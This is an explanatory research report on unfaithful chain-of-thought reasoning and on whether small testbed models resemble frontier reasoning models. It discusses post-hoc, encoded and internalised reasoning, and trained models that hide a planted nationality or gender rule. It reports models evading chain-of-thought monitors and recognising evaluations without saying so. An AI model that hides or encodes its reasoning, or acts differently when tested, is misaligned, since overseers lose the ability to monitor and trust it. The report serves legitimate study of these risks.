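# Checking whether unfaithful reasoning produced in small testbeds resembles that of frontier reasoning models

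## What unfaithful reasoning is and what it means for a testbed to resemble a frontier model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically compute the hypotenuse (13 cm), add up the sides, and then answer 30 cm. Older models wrote a chain of thought mainly when the prompt told them to think step by step. Reasoning models do it by default because their developers have trained them to write long reasoning before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

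The steps a model writes before answering often improve its answer. People may also catch an error, a bias or a bad intention by reading them, before it does harm. That only works if the steps accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and there is a good deal of evidence that they often don't. To study the problem, researchers build small models whose written reasoning is known to misstate how the answer came about. How much they can learn this way about frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, depends on how closely the small models' misstatements resemble those of frontier models.

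### Faithful and unfaithful reasoning

A model's written reasoning is faithful when it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg. Unfaithful reasoning can still read well. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that posed a trigonometry problem and added a cue, meaning planted information that points to an answer, which read "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation in several steps that looked like ordinary arithmetic and ended at 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4.

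Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into four requirements. Each step has to matter (a step doesn't if negating it leaves the answer unchanged), the answer has to depend on the steps, the text has to disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning has to be sound. Soundness fits the list badly because, as they concede, an accurate record of poor reasoning is still faithful. The other three matter for comparing models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes much the same idea as a path, in which the prompt influences the answer through the written text when reasoning is faithful and can bypass that text when it is unfaithful. Under both accounts, a model has to write down only the causally important calculations, not every internal one.

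Faithfulness is about how the reasoning text relates to the model's computation, whereas monitorability is about whether a human or machine reader can use the text to detect what matters more accurately than a baseline guess. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for each without the other. For security analyses, interventions inside the model gave some evidence that its stated reasoning mattered, but AI judges could not grade the analyses reliably even when given the correct answer. In a study of authority cues, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified.

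### Four forms of unfaithfulness

Much of the evidence comes from models not mentioning a cue in the prompt. For example, the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours option C, and the model switches to C but argues for it on other grounds without mentioning the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an omission may only show that the text is incomplete. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, does many things in parallel, and any summary in sentences will leave some of them out. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account, but it is weaker when the omitted cue changed the answer, since most people would want a faithful account to include it.

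*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning post-hoc when a model reaches its answer before its chain of thought, or early in it, and then works backward from the answer to the steps. This seems to be common in at least instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents evidence from these models' internal activity that they often determine the answer before they write any reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer at once and then write down the considerations that settled it. But Lanham and colleagues note that there are more ways for post-hoc reasoning to be unfaithful, and if the text had no influence on the answer, there is little reason to trust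 it.

Encoded reasoning is nearly the opposite case, because the model does use the text, but it relies on a hidden convention in the wording. Liu and colleagues produced this by training a model on reasoning in which they had used a fixed codebook to replace the numerals and task vocabulary with other words, leaving the logical structure intact. Such a model needs its chain of thought to get the answer right, but a paraphrase that keeps the ordinary meaning can destroy the encoded information. Lanham and colleagues looked for this in a 175-billion-parameter model in 2023 and found that it did about as well with paraphrased reasoning as with the original, so its performance probably didn't depend on particular phrasing.

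The last form is internalised reasoning, in which the written reasoning is filler and the model works out the answer internally. This is possible because the network runs once for every token, so even meaningless text gives it extra computation. Liu and colleagues trained models to write reasoning from an unrelated task (for instance, calendar arithmetic in response to a question about strings of ones and zeros) and then answer the original question correctly. They add that researchers had so far demonstrated this behaviour only in models heavily fine-tuned for the purpose. When Lanham and colleagues replaced their model's reasoning with rows of dots, the extra tokens did not improve its accuracy. So there may currently be no internalised reasoning in frontier models for a testbed to resemble.

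These forms can overlap, and they are not quite the same kind of thing. Silence about a cue is an omission a reader finds in the text, while the other three forms concern the text's role in producing the answer. A model may leave out a cue because its answer was already fixed, or for a different reason, and this ambiguity causes most of the difficulty in comparing a testbed with a frontier model.

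### Why researchers build testbeds

Nobody can look up what produced a frontier model's answer. Companies often keep the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) private, and even researchers with access to them may find the computation too spread out to trace. More generally, Liu and colleagues say that no oracle exists that could certify a model's reasoning as healthy.

A testbed is a small model and a task built for controlled study of faithfulness. It is useful because it provides ground truth, which means researchers know what produced an answer, either from how they built the testbed or from direct measurement. In one of their testbeds, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples per task. Each prompt already contained the correct answer, and the model learned to write out a full derivation anyway. They count this reasoning as post-hoc by design.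 That is reasonable but not proven, since a model given the answer could still work through the problem.

Ground truth about a model is different from an answer key for its task, though the two are easy to confuse. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses synthetic problems whose correct chain of steps is known, so anyone can check whether a small transformer has written the right steps. The paper acknowledges that this check is limited, because a model whose steps are all correct may still have produced them as a post-hoc explanation.

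AI researchers use the term model organism for a language model deliberately trained to show a particular fault so that it can be studied. The term comes from biology, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares the practice to inducing a disease in mice to test treatments. A short post, *Three types of model organism*, divides them into worst-case, natural and constructed organisms. Worst-case organisms don't have to be realistic, only harder to deal with than the real problem. Natural ones come out of plausible changes to ordinary training. Constructed ones, which include most of the unfaithful testbeds above, are directly trained to have the property researchers want to study. A finding about a constructed organism carries over to real models only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for that finding. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How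 to train your model organism*, observe that researchers who evaluate tools on such organisms tend to assume this similarity implicitly.

### Three strengths of resemblance

In this report, "reference model" means the frontier or large open-weight model that a testbed is meant to resemble. "Resemble" can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the one before.

- **The same visible behaviour.** Both models follow a professor's cue, for instance, and leave it out of their reasoning about equally often.
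- **The same response when someone alters the reasoning.** If an experimenter cuts the text short, rewords it or swaps in something else, the answers of both models change, or hold, to a similar degree.
- **The same cause.** The same kind of internal process produces the answer in both models and, on the strictest reading, a similar kind of training gave rise to it.

Biologists have argued over a similar list for decades. In the 1980s Willner proposed three criteria for animal models of depression, which van den Berg (2022) describes in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*. Face validity is mainly similarity of symptoms. A model has predictive validity if it correctly separates treatments that work in patients from those that don't. It has construct validity if the animal's behaviour and the human condition share an underlying process and, in a later version of the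 criterion, an origin.

The learned helplessness experiments show that a model can have one kind of validity more clearly than another. Dogs that had received electric shocks they could not escape later accepted shocks passively, even when escape was possible. The model has good predictive validity, since various antidepressants reverse the helplessness and the ineffective drugs that researchers tried do not. Its face validity is more mixed. Helpless animals show many signs that look like depression, but helplessness also occurs with other psychiatric disorders. Van den Berg's example for construct validity is infant monkeys separated from their mothers, which behave much like separated human infants, presumably for the same reason. However, there is no consensus on how the infant condition relates to depression in adults.

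Visible behaviour corresponds to face validity, and cause to construct validity. Altered reasoning corresponds more loosely to predictive validity. Both concern whether model and target react alike to the same intervention, but Willner had treatments in mind. The closer equivalent would be to test whether a detector or remedy that works on the testbed also works on the reference model.

A testbed's validity, like that of a model organism in biology, depends on its purpose. Athéa and Heck (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* that no organism is valid in general, only for particular research questions. A testbed for software that scans reasoning for mentions of a cue may only need to match visible behaviour, while one for a tool that reads internal activity needs something close to the same cause. A testbed that shares a frontier model's internal process but not its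 training history might be enough to test such a tool, but it would be a poor basis for predicting which training methods will make frontier models unfaithful. Biologists still have no universally accepted standard for calling an animal model valid, according to *Logical fallacies in animal model research*, but shared ancestry gives them a reason to expect some carry-over between species. A small model and a frontier model from different developers have no common descent in that sense, although AI researchers can, at some expense, reproduce the parts of training that they suspect cause unfaithful reasoning.

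### Why matching behaviour does not establish a matching cause

Animal studies of the toxin aflatoxin B1 illustrate the problem. Rats and mice process the toxin in broadly similar ways, but mice have an additional detoxification mechanism that humans lack. Athéa and Heck recount that this difference justified extrapolating to humans from rats, but not from mice, when judging whether the toxin causes cancer.

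The corresponding case in language models is a chain of thought that reaches the answer a professor suggested in the prompt but doesn't mention the professor. One explanation is that the cue fixes the answer at the start and the model then writes a justification. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an Alignment Forum post, proposes instead that the cue makes each sentence supporting that answer slightly more likely, and that these small effects add up. To test this on a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the experimenters took chains of thought that had ended at a wrong, cued answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the cue and let the model continue. In general, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the cued answer.

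This is good evidence that the written text carried the cue's influence. It is weaker evidence that the model had not settled on an answer at the start, because a justification written for a fixed answer would probably also become more persuasive as more of it was copied across. Zaman and Srivastava estimated how much of a cue's effect passes through the written reasoning, and found that some does even when the text never mentions the cue. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), however, reports that internal activity can reveal this kind of rationalising before the model writes any reasoning. These results come from different models and set-ups, and both processes seem likely to occur.

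Suppose a testbed model settles on its answer before it starts reasoning, while the cue shifts the reference model's answer during the reasoning. Both could follow the cue equally often and leave it out of their written reasoning equally often. A detector that looks for an early, settled answer would do well on the testbed but could miss all of the reference model's unfaithfulness. Cutting the reasoning off halfway would probably reveal the difference, because the testbed model would keep its answer and the reference model often would not.

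It is also easy for a testbed to match some reasoning model on a single visible rate. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged a cue that the model had followed, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight reasoning models. A testbed almost anywhere in that range will have a rate close to that of at least one of them. An equal rate also doesn't guarantee similar internals. Wang and colleagues compared two model organisms that each showed their trained behaviour 71% of the time, and a tool for reading internal activity found signs of that behaviour more often in one than in the other.

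Matching responses to altered reasoning are stronger evidence because they rule out some of the causes that silence leaves open, but they aren't conclusive. Liu and colleagues warn that removing or replacing a chain of thought can give a model input unlike anything in its training data, and that some model families may be more sensitive to this than others. Two models can therefore change their answers equally often for different reasons, one because it lost reasoning it needed and the other because the input was unfamiliar.

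## How unfaithfulness is produced in small models and how its truth is known

Researchers have four main ways to produce unfaithful reasoning in a small model. They can fine-tune an existing model on reasoning they have chosen, train it to follow a hidden decision rule, edit the facts it stores, or train a new model from scratch on flawed data. Each method gives them a different kind of ground truth.

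### Where the ground truth comes from

Researchers who fine-tune a model on chosen reasoning know whether the model's reasoning is faithful because they designed the training data. Liu and colleagues made their three kinds of model organism this way, and used the model's behaviour before the harmful training as the healthy baseline.

Researchers know a planted rule because they rewarded the model for following it. For example, *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned through reinforcement learning to approve loans based on nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. Researchers can also check whether the model's choices follow the rule. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports using regression to do this for two fine-tuned OpenAI models, whose actual decision weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 and 0.87.

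*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses knowledge editing to make one copy of a model name Berlin as the capital of France and another name London. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each copy's explanation is unfaithful as an account of the other copy's reasoning, but only if the edits worked.

Training from scratch gives the most control, because researchers choose everything the model learns from. They can then get the truth from a program that checks each written step, from a proof about what a model can compute without its chain of thought, or from an experiment that alters the written step and records what happens to the answer. An experiment of this last kind is the basis of the arithmetic testbed that Wang, Alazali and Zhong built for *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive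 Training?*

### An arithmetic problem with one written step

Every training example in this testbed is a single line, such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The general form is a × b − c → d − c → o, where d is the product of a and b. The prompt is a × b − c, the chain of thought is d − c, and the answer is o. All numbers lie between 0 and 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so results wrap around, and 18 − 19 gives 96 rather than −1.

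The model is a transformer with three layers, two attention heads and an internal width of 128. It learns by predicting the next token, and one training run takes about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor. Researchers can therefore train many copies under different conditions, which is infeasible for a frontier model.

The flaw in the data is random noise. After generating a correct example, the researchers replace numbers in the prompt with random ones at a rate ε₁ and numbers in the written step at a rate ε₂, but leave the answer unchanged. If ε₁ is 0.01 and ε₂ is 0.1, the prompt is misleading in about 1% of examples and the written step in about 10%, so the prompt predicts the answer more reliably.

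A model can reach the answer in two ways. In stepwise reasoning it works from the written step, 18 − 19. In skip-step reasoning it works directly from the prompt, 2 × 9 − 19, and the written step has no influence. If $e_1$ is the prompt, $e_2$ the written step and $\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2)$ the model's prediction, the definitions are

$$\text{stepwise: } \hat{f}_2(e_1,e_2) \approx f_2(e_2), \qquad \text{skip-step: } \hat{f}_2(e_1,e_2) \approx f(e_1),$$

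where $f_2(e_2)$ and $f(e_1)$ are the correct values of the two expressions. On a clean example these values are equal, so both kinds of model write the same correct step and the same correct answer. As Zhong (2026), in *emergent reasoning*, a blog post about the work, points out, checking the chain for consistency can't tell them apart.

Altering the step can. Suppose an experimenter replaces 18 with 50, so that the line reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19. A stepwise model now answers 31, and a skip-step model still answers 96. The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of test problems on which the model's most probable answer stays the same after such a change:

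$$\text{INR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_e \, p(e \mid e_{i,1}, e'_{i,2}) = \arg\max_e \, p(e \mid e_{i,1}, \tilde{e}_{i,2})\right\}$$

Here $e'_{i,2}$ is the original step for problem i and $\tilde{e}_{i,2}$ is the altered one. A rate near 0 indicates stepwise reasoning, and a rate near 1 indicates skip-step reasoning.

The ground truth in this testbed has to be measured, because the noise makes one strategy more rewarding than the other but doesn't dictate which one the model adopts. The measurement is also cleaner than the same experiment on a frontier model would be. Noisy training data often include steps that contradict the prompt, so the altered line resembles what the model was trained on. This advantage disappears when the training data contain no noise.

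### The critical noise level

When the training data has no noise, the models reason stepwise, even though skipping the step would fit the data equally well. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to settle on the simpler of two functions that both fit. Subtracting two numbers to get the answer from the intermediate step is simpler than skipping the step, which requires multiplying and then subtracting.

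When the researchers hold the prompt noise fixed and raise the noise in the written step, models keep reasoning stepwise up to a critical level, above which the non-flip rate climbs sharply. That level depends on how noisy the prompt is. Zhong reports that models still reason faithfully when the written step is slightly noisier than the prompt. If accuracy alone determined which source a model used, it would switch as soon as the written step became the less reliable one, so the preference for the simpler computation seems to delay the switch.

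To test this explanation, the researchers made the prompt harder, using (a + b) × c − d, so that the written step had two operations already done. The models then tolerated more noise in the step before they began to skip it. This result fits the explanation well, but the experiment also lowered the modulus from 97 to 29, so the prompt's difficulty was not the only thing that changed.

A further check swapped the two expressions, so that the simple one came first as the prompt and the complex one followed as the "reasoning". The model still used the simple expression, and altering it had nearly the same effect as before. But a different measure, the share of wrong written steps followed by a correct answer, rose from 0 to 1.00, because relying on the simple expression now counted as skipping the reasoning. (The paper's prose gives this change in the reverse direction, but the figures in its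 table fit the definition.) A verdict based on one faithfulness measure can therefore change greatly when only the layout does, which matters when comparing a testbed with a frontier model.

These results also suggest how to build a control model. A transformer trained on clean steps should reason step by step, while one with the same architecture, task and training budget but trained on noisy steps may not.

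### Phases of training

A model can reason in several different ways over a single training run. One model, trained for 62,500 steps with 1% noise in the prompt and 10% in the step, went through four phases.

Within about the first 1,000 steps, the model learned the format, meaning where the operators and arrows go. It then reasoned stepwise and reached about 90% accuracy, the most it could achieve by relying on a written step that is wrong a tenth of the time. Accuracy stayed flat during the mixed phase that followed. In this phase, the model gave the shared answer if the prompt and the step agreed, and spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers if they disagreed. Finally, the model became unfaithful as it began to skip the step, which raised its accuracy by about nine percentage points, to about 99%.

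Other noise levels stopped the process earlier:

| Noise in prompt | Noise in written step | Reasoning at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | Mixed |
| 10% | 1% | Stepwise |

Wang, Alazali and Zhong call the mixed phase implicit self-verification, and they find that the model's internal states separate consistent from inconsistent chains most sharply around this time. The name overstates this a little, because the model doesn't write that anything is wrong and the conflict shows only in its probabilities. Spreading those probabilities evenly also isn't the best response to a conflict. When both sources are equally noisy, an ideal predictor would concentrate its probability on the two candidate answers, with nearly half on each. According to the paper's appendix, the model with equal noise was still short of this optimum when training ended.

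The phases also depend on the size of the model relative to the task. A five-layer model moved on to skipping so quickly that the rise in uncertainty, which marks the mixed phase, disappeared. When the researchers raised the modulus to 113, the phases were visible again. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one small network, though going from three layers to five provides very little evidence about frontier models.

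Variation between runs is probably the bigger concern for anyone reusing the recipe. The researchers fixed the prompt noise at 10%, varied the step noise from 0.1% to 90%, and repeated this on three training sets drawn from the same distribution with different random seeds. The boundaries between phases were irregular. The timing of the transitions differed between seeds, and in some cases the model's final phase did too. So it isn't safe to label a model unfaithful based on the noise in its training data. Each trained copy needs its own non-flip rate, measured at the checkpoint used in the comparison.

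### The shortcut experiment

One experiment uses something closer to the cues that researchers plant in frontier models' prompts. The prompt is (a ± b) × c and the written step is d × c, where d is the value of a ± b and the modulus is 38. For some values of c, the answer is easy to guess without working out d. If c is 0, the answer is always 0. If c is 19, the answer is 0 when d is even and 19 when d is odd. Wang, Alazali and Zhong treat 0, 2 and 19 as shortcut values and liken them to a professor's suggestion, though 2 is a strange choice because it gives an answer of 0 only about one time in 19. They compare the non-flip rate on shortcut problems with the rate on a full test set.

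The paper says the rate is consistently lower on the shortcut problems, but "lower" is very likely a slip for "higher". It takes the result as a sign of more skipping, yet by its own definition a lower rate means that altering the step changes the answer more often, which is a sign of less skipping. The caption to the figure that plots these rates correctly treats a rate that "becomes large early" as the sign of unfaithfulness. Two further measures in the appendix agree with the caption. On shortcut problems, correct answers follow wrong steps more often, and altering the step shifts the model's probabilities less.

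Even with the direction corrected, the comparison is weaker than it looks. If c is 0, the product is 0 whatever d is, so altering d can't change the answer of a perfectly stepwise model. If the experimenter replaces d at random and leaves c alone, such a model would, by simple counting, have a non-flip rate of about 52% on the shortcut problems and about 8% on the full set. We should therefore expect a large difference between the two sets even if the model never skips. A fairer test would count only alterations that should change the answer, and so would a fairer version of any experiment that alters a frontier model's reasoning.

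### When wrong steps are a passing phase

In the arithmetic testbed, longer training on noisy steps made the model less faithful. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) report roughly the opposite in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on a made-up knowledge base of 1,000 entities and their attributes, with no deliberate errors in the training data. One task was to identify which of several entities had the highest or lowest value of an attribute, and another was to sort them. The models learned to write down each entity's value before answering.

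Pengmei and colleagues measured an "unfaithfulness gap": how often the model's final answer was right, minus how often the answer and the written steps were both right. Early in training the gap was near zero because the model got nothing right. It grew as correct answers with wrong steps became common, then closed late in training. On harder problems, with more entities to compare, the gap peaked higher and closed later. They conclude that a model can learn a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the steps.

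That may be right, but the gap is a poor measure of whether the model used its steps. If Alice, Bob and Chloe are 65, 72 and 68 inches tall and the model writes 66, 72 and 68, it can still correctly name Bob as the tallest by comparing the numbers it wrote. That answer would come from the text, but the case would still add to the gap. For sorting, the gap is also wider because the answer score gives partial credit and the combined score doesn't.

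A closed gap is similarly inconclusive, since a skip-step model could also get both the steps and the answers right. Pengmei and colleagues swapped internal activity between runs of their models to see which parts the answer depended on. For comparing and sorting, they found no clear link between particular tokens and the answer in the models that wrote out steps.

The two studies give opposite advice. Wang, Alazali and Zhong warn that prolonged training may reduce faithfulness, while Pengmei and colleagues suggest prolonged training to make steps and answers agree. Both could be correct in their own settings, because the effect of further training depends on whether the steps in the training data are reliable. The arithmetic models trained on clean data also ended up reasoning step by step. A testbed's faithfulness therefore depends on when its builders stopped training, and it is hard to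 say which stage, if any, corresponds to a finished frontier model.

### Checkable steps and provable limits

Longer written problems allow a more realistic kind of failure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on synthetic school mathematics problems. A program can check every step against the quantities each problem requires. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and all the steps the models learned from were valid. On new problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid steps, but this rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid chains at 23 operations had no errors of form or arithmetic, only other errors such as using the wrong quantities from the problem.

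So models can produce flawed reasoning without being trained on flawed data. Problems harder than those in training may be enough, and this seems closer than random noise to how a frontier model might go wrong. The earlier *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers that learned to solve mazes from correct search records. The validity of their reasoning fell as the mazes got harder.

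Puduppully and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the training data, and the results show why validity and faithfulness need separate tests. Some models learned from steps that belonged to unrelated problems. They still answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly, but a model that wrote no steps got 88%, so the borrowed steps were probably useless. For other models, the researchers scrambled the tokens in roughly the first 30% of each training chain's sentences. None of the chains these models wrote passed the checker, yet the models solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without steps, so the invalid text evidently helped. The researchers note that they did not measure whether the steps caused the answers.

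None of the from-scratch results so far involves reinforcement learning, which is how developers usually train frontier reasoning models. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against reading these steps as thoughts, reports a test of reinforcement learning on maze models that had learned from swapped steps. Rewarding correct answers improved the models' solutions, but the validity of their steps remained very low.

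A mathematical proof can show in advance whether a model needs its chain of thought. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask a model to multiply a long sequence of elements from a finite group (a set of operations, such as rearrangements of objects, that can be combined). The chain of thought records the running product. A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token it produces, so a long enough sequence needs more steps than the model can fit into a single pass. For one group with 60 elements, they show that the accuracy of any transformer that loses the content of its chain falls to chance, 1 in 60, once the sequence is long enough. As predicted, their small models solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements, and dropped to chance when the experimenters erased the chain.

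This guarantees that the text matters, whatever the training method, but it doesn't rule out encoded reasoning, and it doesn't apply to short sequences, which a model can handle in one pass. The arithmetic testbed is at the other extreme, because a three-layer model can do its two small operations without writing anything. A testbed for post-hoc reasoning needs a task like that. The tasks that He and colleagues describe would make good controls, because on long inputs the model can't have the answer before it writes its reasoning.

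### What these models cannot show

The arithmetic model's vocabulary consists of 97 numbers and a handful of symbols, so the model cannot mention a cue. Its acknowledgement rate, the share of cue-following answers whose reasoning includes a statement that the cue was used, is therefore undefined, and recording it as 0% in a comparison with a frontier model would be a mistake. Researchers could add a symbol that means "I used the shortcut", but the model would probably produce it about as often as it appeared in the training data. The rate would then reflect the designers' choice rather than anything the model had developed.

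The same limit rules out several other signatures. There is only one way to write 18 − 19 in this format, so nobody can test for encoded reasoning by rewording the step. The models can't admit to part of an influence, express doubt in words, or write that they have noticed a mistake and are going back. They can't respond to a professor's authority either, because they never learned what a professor is. The school mathematics models write English-like sentences, but these follow a fixed template that has no place for admissions, doubts or corrections.

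Answer locking, in which the answer is settled before or early in the reasoning, is an intermediate case. When the reasoning has only one written step, an experimenter can find out whether the answer depends on that step, but not how commitment to the answer builds up over a long argument. The school mathematics and group problems have longer chains, which give the experimenter more steps to test.

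## Setting up a fair comparison

Before running any check, an experimenter has to choose a reference model, match the task, find out what access the developer allows, and decide how small a difference must be to count as a match. Leaving these choices until the results are in is risky, because with enough models and tasks to pick from, almost any testbed will resemble some model on some task.

### Choosing and dating the reference model

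Most published figures on unfaithful reasoning are for models from 2025 and early 2026. A testbed that matches one of these models may still be useful, but the match is weak evidence that it resembles newer ones. The best source on newer models is usually the system card, a safety report that the developer publishes with the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests similar to the cue experiments. OpenAI changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and a second model (the monitor) reads the reasoning and judges whether the change influenced the answer. The score, g-mean², is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. Averaged over these and other tests, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning.

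This score measures monitorability, so it can't be compared with a testbed's acknowledgement rate. A monitor may work out that a hint mattered without the reasoning ever acknowledging it. Running the same test on the testbed and the frontier models is better, and this is now feasible for testbeds whose models write in ordinary language. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite, along with code for computing the score and a filter that makes the hint-style estimates less sensitive to noise.

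Published figures can also change. Nineteen days after releasing the card, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores and added results on updated versions of some alignment tests. It warns against comparing scores across cards, because graders and datasets change over time. Anyone who reuses a figure should therefore record the model version, reasoning effort setting, date and card revision.

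Even a carefully recorded profile may soon be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared about eleven weeks after the GPT-6 Astra card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new Astra is better than the old one at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### When the reference model recognises a test

A frontier model may recognise that a prompt is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A small testbed model probably won't, and the arithmetic transformer can't. If the frontier model behaves differently as a result, this difference in awareness will confound the comparison.

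When OpenAI had models continue real coding tasks in a simulated workspace, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. In scenarios that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had designed to test for deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning showed it in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and its short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

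These figures come from reading the chain of thought, so they are probably too low. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of evaluations is significant and "not always verbalized". For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

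Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better, so an experimenter can't treat a measured rate of unfaithfulness as a minimum. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The effect of awareness on cue experiments is also hard to predict. A model that suspects a test of honesty might mention the professor more readily, while one that thinks the professor is a trick might not follow the cue at all.

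Varying the prompts is a precaution against the model recognizing that it is being tested. Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was in a test. The set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to be aware of the test even when it didn't write so (quoted in Willison, 2025). A set of a thousand questions that all mention the same Stanford professor has the same weakness.

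Another precaution is to report each rate twice, once for all cases and once without those in which the model says it suspects a test. OpenAI did this for its coding simulation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol over all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had voiced such a suspicion. The two figures are reassuringly close, but the exclusion can't remove cases where a model suspects a test without saying so. In a cue experiment, excluding cases this way could also bias the results, because a model that writes openly about the test may also tend to write openly about the cue.

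### Matching the need for written reasoning

If a model can answer a question without writing anything, its answer need not depend on the reasoning it writes. If a task is easy for the reference model and hard for the testbed, that difference alone may make them respond differently to altered reasoning. The experimenter can check for this by measuring each model's accuracy on the task with and without written reasoning.

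Lanham and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model shows how much this varies by task:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% |
| Commonsense text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% |

Both columns matter because the same 15-point gain can come from very different models. A model that goes from 28% to 43% still gets most questions wrong with reasoning, while one that goes from 80% to 95% already gets most of them right without it. The guessing rate also matters, since 28% is not far above the 20% expected by chance on questions with five options.

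Lanham and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the same answer with and without its chain of thought. They treated frequent matches as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. On this measure, models relied on their reasoning more as size increased to 13 billion parameters, and less beyond that. They concluded that larger, more capable models reason less faithfully on most of the tasks they studied. If this pattern held generally, a small testbed would differ from any frontier model in faithfulness simply because of its size.

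Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models. They found a similar pattern in some of them, but the turning point was not fixed at 13 billion parameters. It came at about 1 billion in the Pythia family, and in Llama 2 reliance on the chain of thought seemed to start falling somewhere below 7 billion.

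They also found a flaw in the measure. Some weak models favour a particular letter when they can't solve a question. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so looks highly unfaithful, even though it has no hidden route to the answer. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and counted how often a model picked the same letter again. They then divided the original score by this rate:

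$$U = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{NoCoT}(x)=\text{CoT}(x)\right], \qquad U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, NoCoT and CoT are the model's answers without and with reasoning, and $N$ is the share of questions on which it picks the same letter after the shuffle. With this correction, the small models no longer looked especially unfaithful. But the corrected score was strongly correlated with accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 (1 is a perfect straight-line fit), compared with 0.025 for the original. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so strongly correlated with accuracy is informative about faithfulness.

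Some of that correlation is built into the correction. On questions with four options, a model that always answers correctly, with or without reasoning, has an original score of 1. After a random shuffle, the correct answer keeps its letter about a quarter of the time, so the model's corrected score is about 4. The model that always picks A scores 1 on both versions. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models whether or not they use their reasoning.

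Accuracy also distorts the original score. A model that answers a share $a$ of questions correctly without reasoning and a share $b$ correctly with it must give the same correct answer both times on at least $a + b - 1$ of them. For ARC Easy, this minimum is about 92%. A model could rely entirely on its written reasoning and still look post-hoc on this task, because it would have reached most of the same answers without it.

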